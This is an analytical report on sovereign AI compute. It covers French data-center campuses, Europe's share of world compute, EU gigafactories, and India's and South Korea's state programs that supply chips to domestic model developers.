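This is 3% of the compute at Colossus 2, but more than three times what Mistral used to train Large 4.

The planned campus at **Fouju** is the French project of Abu Dhabi's MGX. In 2025, the partners estimated that the first phase would cost €8.5 billion, at most 28% of what the Emirates had pledged three months earlier. At its full 1.4 gigawatts, the campus would be larger than any site operating in late 2026. Mistral is a partner, so the campus could eventually give it far more compute than the Bruyères-le-Châtel site.

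Cambrai would be a co-location site, where customers usually bring their own servers. Brookfield can spend its full pledge without buying any AI chips, so the site's compute will depend on who rents space there.

Le Bosquel is the clearest failure, even though the government had already identified the site as ready for development. Laurent cites a Bloomberg report that Fluidstack chose to concentrate on the United States instead. Another developer could still use the land and its grid connection.

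Fluidstack's withdrawal removes about 9% of the €109 billion, while Mistral's loan is less than 1% of it. Neither figure includes the smaller pledges from companies such as Amazon and Digital Realty, which expand existing sites gradually and attract less attention. Still, more than a year and a half after the summit, the largest pledges had led to plans and some early work but no gigawatt campus.

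### What nuclear power solves

Nuclear plants supply about two-thirds of France's electricity. In 2024 the country exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, which is an average of:

89,000 GWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10 GW

That would be enough to power all the French campuses above several times over, with very low carbon emissions. Few other European countries could supply a gigawatt campus without first building new power plants.

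However, France's electricity surplus shrinks in cold weather, when many homes use electric heating, and in 2022 reactor repairs made the country a net importer. France already sells the surplus to its neighbors, so if data centers used it, Italy or Germany would have to generate more electricity themselves.

A national power surplus also doesn't help a site that has no power line. In the most crowded parts of the Paris region, operators wait up to nine years for a connection, longer than it takes to get permits and build the data center (Loupia, 2026, *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France*). The region's planning agency blames part of the delay on developers who reserve capacity for data centers they may never build, which keeps serious projects waiting.

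Developers can avoid the queue by building at former power stations, which already have land and strong grid connections. La Lettre's *France's EDF plugs old power stations into data centre boom* (2026) reports that the state-owned utility EDF is setting up a unit to turn old fossil-fuel plants into data center sites. The number of these sites is limited, and some are far from the internet hubs that inference customers prefer.

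Data centers raise local concerns even where electricity is low-carbon. The association Data for Good estimates that a planned 400-megawatt site at Gauriaguet, near Bordeaux, would use as much electricity as 730,000 homes and as much water as 209,000 people (Loupia, 2026, *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest*). The electricity estimate seems to assume that the site runs at full power all year, since it would then use about 4,800 kilowatt-hours for each of those homes, which is close to the French average. At the more typical 60–80% of capacity, the site would use as much electricity as about 440,000 to 580,000 homes.

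The French also disagree about who should get the electricity. At a G7 lunch in June 2026, Mensch warned that France risked handing its cheap electricity to American technology companies (Stan, 2026, *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*). "You have to control the infrastructure," he said. A month later, Mistral agreed to rent some of its infrastructure to Microsoft. Mensch's warning and the deal are compatible if control means operating the data center, since Mistral decides what happens when the contract ends, but French electricity will serve an American company until then.

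### Europe's share of the world's compute

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. Most of this compute is in the Nordic countries. The figure includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the European Union's share is smaller.

Five percent may be too high. The same forecast lists AI data centers with at least 10 megawatts and expects them to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It also puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year and its current growth at about 2.2 times per year. Together, these figures imply:

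2 ÷ (30 × 2.2) ≈ 3%

The list leaves out small sites and AI chips in ordinary data centers, so the true share is probably between 3% and 5%.

Europe 2031 expects European capacity to reach almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, with 37% of it in France. The continent's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and then fall back to slightly above 5% as other regions grew. France would have:

0.37 × 21 ≈ 7.8 GW

The forecast assumes that companies will complete most of their announced projects, which is optimistic given the case of Le Bosquel. Bruyères-le-Châtel, Fouju, Cambrai and Gauriaguet have a combined planned capacity of about 2.8 gigawatts, so nearly two-thirds of the French forecast must come from other projects.

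### Public supercomputers and gigafactories

The EU and its member states share the cost of supercomputers through EuroHPC. The largest, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025 and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. The next machine of this class, Alice Recoque, will use AMD chips and be in Bruyères-le-Châtel, France, the same town as Mistral's data center.

These machines are useful to universities and start-ups, which can apply for time on them at little or no cost. They are too small for frontier training, and many users share them. JUPITER has about 2% of the compute at Colossus 2. Mistral's 13,800 chips alone would have more AI capacity than JUPITER.

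The European Commission wants to close some of the gap by supporting AI gigafactories, which are data centers with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It announced the plan in February 2025 and set a goal of €20 billion for up to five of them, in partnership with private companies. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries. The formal competition was planned for late 2025 but was delayed into 2026. In January 2026 the EU changed EuroHPC's rules to let it support the sites. A gigafactory that won funding after that would be unlikely to open before 2028.

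If a gigafactory used chips like the GB300, it would compare with the largest American sites as follows:

| | One gigafactory (planned) | Largest American site (installed) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 250,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e (Colossus 2) |
| IT power | about 215 MW | 1,037 MW (New Carlisle) |

One gigafactory would have a little over a fifth of the compute or power that a single American company had installed in 2026, and all five together would slightly exceed Colossus 2. Newer chips would make the gigafactories faster, but the American sites will also be larger by then.

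The €20 billion budget also looks small. At Epoch AI's general cost per megawatt, a 215-megawatt gigafactory would cost about $8 billion, and five would cost about $41 billion, nearly twice the budget. Unless private partners add much more, the EU will have to build fewer sites or accept slower chips.

The difference in speed may matter even more. SpaceXAI was running 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 eight months after clearing the land. The EU announced its gigafactories and, eleven months later, was still amending the rules that would let it choose a site. Public funding requires open competition and agreement among governments, and those steps are hard to shorten.

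### Self-sufficiency or specialization

Supporters of self-sufficiency think Europe needs a much larger share of the world's compute. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful part of that compute. The loss of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 made the worry about being cut off concrete. Mistral says that customers in finance, manufacturing and health care now ask above all for assurance that nobody can switch off their AI.

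In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, the continent reaches 15% of world compute by 2031 instead of about 5%. With a world total of 373 gigawatts, the additional capacity would be:

(0.15 × 373) − 21 ≈ 35 GW

At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $1.3 trillion, or more than ten times the French pledges of 2025. The forecast also assumes that chip factories are running close to capacity, so Europe could get the extra chips only if other regions, mainly the United States, received fewer. A plan for independence from the United States would therefore need the American government to approve the chip exports.

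Part of the extra capacity in this scenario would also belong to American companies that built in Europe, so that part would remain subject to American law.

Europe could instead specialize in parts of the industry where it is already strong and buy the rest. ASML's monopoly on advanced lithography machines, for example, arguably gives Europe more bargaining power than another 10% of the world's data centers would. Specialization could also mean adapting AI models for factories, banks and hospitals, where European companies have data and expertise that American developers lack. This would cost far less than building 35 gigawatts of data centers and bring economic benefits sooner.

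Specialization works for Europe only as long as others keep selling it what it doesn't make. Europe would also find it hard to threaten to withhold ASML's machines, because the most advanced ones contain American components and the US government already influences where ASML can sell them. Cutting off the machines would eventually reduce the supply of chips Europe needs.

The case for specialization seems stronger for training frontier models, and the case for self-sufficiency for running existing ones. A 3–5% share of the world's compute in July 2026 would have given Europe about 1.3 to 2.2 million H100e, roughly as much as OpenAI used in December 2025. That should be enough to keep essential services running on open-weight models during a cutoff. However, Europe lacks control over those chips, because foreign companies run many of the sites and rent the chips to customers who would also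 want to keep their access. Contracts that give hospitals and public agencies priority in an emergency would cost much less than tripling Europe's share, and Large 4 would give them a European model to run.

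## India and South Korea: governments that supply chips to domestic model builders

The governments of India and South Korea both supply AI chips to model developers they have chosen. Each program has less than 0.1% of the world's AI compute. South Korea's program has produced several large open-weight models, one of which ranked tenth in the world in August 2026. India's models are smaller and are strongest in Indian languages.

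### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is 10 million). The Mission signs up private cloud companies that own chips and pays part of the bill when approved users rent them, but buys few chips itself. The initial target was 10,000 GPUs, and by March 2026 these companies had committed 38,231, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

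The government's press office, PIB, gives the price as ₹65 per GPU per hour, or about $0.75. This seems to be close to an average across all kinds of chips. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* reports that the cloud companies' average price was ₹115.85. The government reportedly pays 40% of the bill, which leaves the user with:

0.60 × ₹115.85 ≈ ₹70

The chips that model developers want cost more. veda.ng, a personal website that compiles official documents and press reports on the Mission, lists winning bids from May 2025 of ₹153 an hour for an H100 and ₹323 for a B200. With the same subsidy, users would pay about ₹92 for the H100 and ₹194 for the B200. The H100 price would still be low, since India's IT minister put the world price of a GPU hour at up to ₹259.

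The Indian government selects model developers through a separate process. It received more than 500 proposals and chose 12 developers in the first two phases. By July 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

Sarvam AI, a start-up from Bengaluru, has the largest allotment with published terms. It reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months at a cost of ₹246.71 crore, of which the government covered ₹98.68 crore, exactly the usual 40%. The hourly price also fits the official bids:

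4,096 × 24 hours × 182.5 days ≈ 17.9 million GPU hours

₹2,467 million ÷ 17.9 million ≈ ₹138 per hour

Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government's subsidy could convert into a 1–2% stake in Sarvam, which a funding round valued at $1.5 billion. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the roughly $11 million subsidy.

### Most of India's subsidized chips were idle

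The number of GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission is a poor measure of how much computing Indian developers do. In June 2025, providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. According to a later letter to the providers, reported by the Economic Times, the Mission had assigned 12,638 of 33,099 committed GPUs to users, who were running only 7,418, or 22% of the committed total.

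Spending was also low. By February 9, 2026, the agency that runs the Mission had received ₹401 crore, or 3.9% of the five-year budget. This is partly because the government pays for chips only when somebody uses them. But the budget also covers training courses, data and start-up financing, so idle GPUs cannot explain all the unspent money.

ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects. That is about half of Sarvam's reported allotment, so the total must leave out most of the computing for large models. The whole pool could supply those hours in about ten days:

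9.3 million ÷ (38,231 × 24) ≈ 10

The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, had warned in 2025 that strict eligibility rules would leave the chips underused.

### Sarvam and the other Indian models

Sarvam released two models in early 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It trained both from scratch in India, as Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, notes. By Sarvam's account, the larger model uses about 10.3 billion parameters per token and learned from 12 trillion tokens:

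6 × (10.3 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 operations

This is about a fifth of the computation used to train the Emirati model Falcon 180B in 2023. Sarvam's allotment of 4,096 H100s, running at 30% of their 16-bit speed, could have performed about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in six months, or 26 times as many as the model took. Sarvam also needed chips for its smaller model, for experiments and for later stages of training, and it may not have had all of them for the full period. Still, a shortage of chips does not seem to be the main reason the model is small, and data and experience may have been scarcer.

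Sarvam reported a score of 90.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, roughly level with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Many models now score around 90%, so the test no longer separates good models from the best. Sarvam's results in Indian languages are more distinctive. In its own comparisons, the 105-billion-parameter model's answers beat those of similar-sized models about 90% of the time. Independent tests would be better evidence, but few benchmarks cover languages such as Odia or Malayalam.

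Other developers in the program have focused on particular uses. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has built multilingual models, including one with 17 billion parameters, and Gnani AI has built a model that takes speech and answers in speech. People who cannot read or type easily may find such a model more useful than one that scores higher in mathematics. The newest models are the Chariot-1 family, which Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched in November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

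That month, Sarvam also announced a service that runs other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Critics asked why a company with government support for Indian models was building a business on foreign ones. The government denied any misuse, and Sarvam said the service runs on GPUs it bought with private money, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, see the dispute as a symptom of a policy that backs a few companies without building an industry around them.

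Their criticism seems fairer than the one aimed at Sarvam. An Indian company that runs a Chinese model's weights on chips in India gives its customers a stronger model than any built in India, and the Chinese developer cannot switch it off.

### The private campuses

The Mission is small beside what private companies have announced for India.

| Company | Announced | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $15 billion over five years, mainly for a gigawatt-scale campus in Visakhapatnam | Cloud regions in Mumbai and Delhi |
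| Microsoft | $17.5 billion over four years | Cloud regions in western and southern India |
| Amazon | $35 billion by 2030, for all its Indian businesses | Cloud regions in Mumbai and Hyderabad |
| Reliance | About $110 billion over seven years, including gigawatt-scale data centers in Jamnagar | No AI capacity confirmed at Jamnagar |

These sums are not comparable because Amazon's includes warehouses and delivery, and Reliance's includes energy projects. Google's $15 billion is the most specific, but at Epoch AI's general figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for only about 0.4 gigawatts of AI data center. Google's Indian partners, Adani and Airtel, would have to finance part of the campus, or Google would have to fill some of it with cheaper equipment.

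A full gigawatt with as much compute per watt as Colossus 2 would have about 1.2 million H100e, roughly 40 times the Mission's pool. Far less than that was running, and nearly all of India's compute in TRG Datacenters' 2025 ranking was only planned. The three American companies do not publish how many AI chips they have in each country, although some of their Indian cloud regions offered training chips as early as 2023.

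If the companies finish these campuses, they will own most of the AI compute in India and decide who may use it. The Mission could still rent chips from them for Indian developers, as it now does from smaller providers.

### South Korea's contest

The South Korean government launched a contest in June 2025 to develop a national AI model. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The government gives the teams chips and data, evaluates them about every six months and moves the losers' resources to the winners.

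| Date | Decision | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Chose five of 15 applicants | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud, NC AI |
| January 2026 | Removed Naver Cloud and NC AI | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| February 2026 | Added a replacement | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Motif Technologies |
| August 2026 | Removed Motif Technologies | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
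| February 2027 (planned) | Will choose two finalists | Two of these three |

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the government's support in the first round. The government rented about 3,000 H100e from SK Telecom and Naver and divided them among the other three teams. It spent around $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, which only Upstage accepted.

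NC AI finished last in January, but Naver was eliminated because its model used components from Alibaba's Qwen models to process images and sound. This broke a rule that the government made only after the teams had submitted their models. They could copy foreign designs but had to train every component themselves. Naver said it had its own versions of the Qwen components and could swap them in at any time, but the government refused to reinstate it.

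The August result was more controversial. Motif had the best benchmark results and still came last, as the full scores in 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, show:

| Team | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
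| Motif Technologies | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The weights decided the outcome. Motif led LG by 10 percentage points on benchmarks (4.0 of 40) and trailed it by 12 on the other two parts combined (7.2 of 60). If w is the weight of the benchmarks, Motif would have beaten LG when:

10w > 12(1 − w), or w > 0.55

The actual weight was 0.40. Had benchmarks counted for more than 55% of the total, LG would have gone out instead.

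The ministry defended its evaluation weights by saying that a national model has to be useful to companies and public agencies. This is reasonable, and the teams had not objected to the criteria beforehand. But in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026), several academics said the government should define usability more precisely. One suggested measuring response times and running costs instead of relying on impressions. An executive at a Korean company noted that usability can depend on the interface and outside tools as well as on the model.

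One or more teams also faced a complaint that they had tuned their models to the benchmarks. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis, whose index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points, to investigate. Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorization, according to 안 (2026), *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

### How good the Korean models are

Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index in August. That ranked it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026) in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. The preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on an older version of the index two months later. If Motif 3's score comes from the same version, the eliminated Korean model was well ahead of the preview, and Downing was wrong to call the preview the best model from outside the United States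 and China.

The surviving teams' models are weaker by this measure. SK Telecom's benchmark points imply an index score of about 35. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that SK Telecom's model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters. The ministry praised the model's results in mathematics and Korean.

None of the models reached the 95% target. The leading model scored about 58 on the previous version of the index in October. Motif's 47 was about 81% of that score, and SK Telecom's 35 was about 60%. A percentage of an index score is a crude measure of capability, but the government set its target as a percentage.

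The contest contributed little to South Korea's third place in notable models in 2025, because it chose its teams only in August of that year. LG AI Research released four of South Korea's five models. LG, SK Telecom and Naver had all trained large language models before ChatGPT appeared, so the country already had experienced teams. Third place also required only two models, because no lower-ranked country had more than one.

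The contest will affect the 2026 count more, because Epoch AI lists all four second-round models as notable. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung cited the August results when he called South Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers. That ranking is plausible, but second-placed China had six times as many notable models as South Korea in 2025.

### The government's chips and Nvidia's promise

The South Korean government paid for 10,104 GPUs (7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s) from its 2025 budget. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that only 51.8% were in use in September 2026. In November, Ryu said the 10,000 GPUs had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). Use may have risen in those two months, or Ryu may have counted every chip the government had assigned to a project.

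In June 2026 the South Korean government chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice to supply another 10,000 GPUs for about 2 trillion won ($1.5 billion) (최, 2026, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*). Some will be from Nvidia's new Vera Rubin generation.

Nvidia's promise is much larger. In October 2025 it announced up to 260,000 GPUs for South Korea: 50,000 each for the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and the rest for Naver. If all of them were as fast as a B200, they would amount to:

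260,000 × 2.3 ≈ 600,000 H100e

The promised supply of chips is about 30 times the government's first purchase. The buyers have to pay for the chips, and most of the compute would belong to companies that are free to use it for cars, factories or memory design.

After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, the company confirmed to the science ministry its plan to supply GPUs to South Korea (The Korea Times, *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation*, 2026). The government expects the rest of its own share by early 2027. But industry observers said some of Nvidia's commitments may have rested on Huang's verbal assurances (Nam, *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*, 2026).

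### Bargaining power from memory

Almost every leading AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia cannot easily get outside South Korea. Counterpoint Research estimates that SK Hynix and Samsung earned nearly 80% of the world's revenue from this memory in late 2025. Micron, the third supplier, could not replace them for years.

This has probably helped South Korea get Nvidia's attention, but the country's share of the chips is still modest. Even if Nvidia delivered all 260,000 GPUs in a single year, they would be only about 4% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026:

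0.26 ÷ 5.9 = 4.4%

South Korea also cannot easily threaten to withhold memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung sell them under contract, and Nvidia is one of their largest customers. Stopping shipments would damage South Korea's most valuable export industry and cut off the supply of the GPUs the country wants. Memory is therefore more useful for getting priority access to GPUs than for forcing concessions.

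Kan and colleagues argue that Nvidia gains from national AI programs, while the South Korean government's AI ambitions may not serve the shareholders of the memory companies SK Hynix and Samsung. A government that wants domestic companies to help finance AI projects will turn to those with the largest profits.

### The two allotments compared

Converting the Korean chips to H100-equivalents is simple, because an H200 is as fast as an H100 at arithmetic:

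(7,848 × 2.3) + 2,256 ≈ 20,000 H100e

India's pool is a mixture that includes chips much weaker than an H100. Prices give a rough guide to the average. If a chip's price is proportional to its speed, the pool amounts to:

38,231 × (115.85 ÷ 153) ≈ 29,000 H100e

The prices date from 2025 and the pool has grown since, so this estimate could be wrong by a third or more. Each program's share is its H100e divided by the roughly 44 million H100e that the world had in July 2026.

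| | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs in the program | 38,231 | 10,104 |
| Compute (H100e) | about 29,000 | about 20,000 |
| Share of world compute | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| GPUs reported in use | 22% | 52% |
| Compute in use (H100e) | about 6,000 | about 11,000 |
| H100e in the program per million people | 20 | 390 |

The public compute pools in India and South Korea together had about 3% as much compute as OpenAI used in December 2025. Each country's total compute is larger, since this figure covers only the public programs.

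India's program is nominally larger, but South Korea's had nearly twice as much compute in use and almost 20 times as much per person. Chip allocations to the leading developers do not explain the difference in models. Each Korean finalist has about 1,000 B200s (2,300 H100e) for the second half of 2026, while Sarvam had 4,096 H100e. Korean teams started with more experience, and companies such as SK Telecom also have their own chips.

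South Korea pays more for its chips. The ministry values the GPUs for one team at 40 billion won for six months:

40 billion won ÷ (1,000 × 4,380 hours) ≈ 9,100 won, or $6.80 per hour

An Indian provider bid about $3.70 an hour for the same type of chip in May 2025. GPUs may have become more expensive in the 15 months between the two prices, and the Korean price may include more services.

South Korea is also further ahead in putting its models to use. Upstage is building its model into the web portal Daum. The 2027 budget sets aside 250 billion won for a public chatbot service based on Korean models, involving three groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026) reports that officials expect to serve 10 million people a day, a fifth of the population, with about 2,000 rented B200s, which is fewer chips than the contest uses.

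### Is a contest the right way to reach the frontier?

Critics of the Korean contest say it spread scarce chips over too many teams. A team with 1,000 B200s running at 30% of their 16-bit speed for six months could perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. Even if the team used all of that for a final training run, leaving nothing for experiments, it would have about half the estimated compute of Kimi K3's final run and 2% of Grok 4's. Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026) criticizes the government for spending 200 billion won on the contest and then reconsidering it.

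In October 2026 the South Korean government announced a separate frontier AI project, to begin in 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. Officials said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, previewed in April, had changed the competition. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the project aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. The state will buy shares instead of giving grants, and companies must add private money.

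Most of the budget is for 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. 최's headline gives the speed of one as 35 quadrillion operations per second, probably on 4-bit numbers. At half that speed on 8-bit numbers, each would equal almost nine H100s, and the whole purchase would be:

10,000 × 8.8 ≈ 88,000 H100e

This is more than four times the government's first 10,104 GPUs, but only 8% of what Colossus 2 had in June 2026. The budget of 3.85 trillion won is about $285,000 per GPU, nearly five times what Mistral is paying for each GB300. The difference per H100e is much smaller, roughly $32,000 compared with Mistral's $24,000. The Korean figure may also include buildings or running costs.

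Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the original plan was to give this work to the contest's two finalists. The ministry decided that raising their support from about 1,000 GPUs each to more than 10,000 would look like favoritism, so it will hold a new selection (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). An opposition lawmaker objected that a company with 16 trillion won of public and private capital could benefit a particular group exclusively, and that raising the private share could burden businesses.

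Two academics doubt that South Korea needs both programs. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies to use the frontier model if it succeeds, which would leave the contest's winners with little purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to define its goal first because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae replies that many industries need cheaper, specialized models.

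Choi's objection is harder to answer. Ten thousand Vera Rubin GPUs could repeat a training run like Kimi K3's, so a lack of chips need not stop South Korea from matching the Chinese models of July 2026. But Moonshot will probably have released a better model by the time the chips are running.
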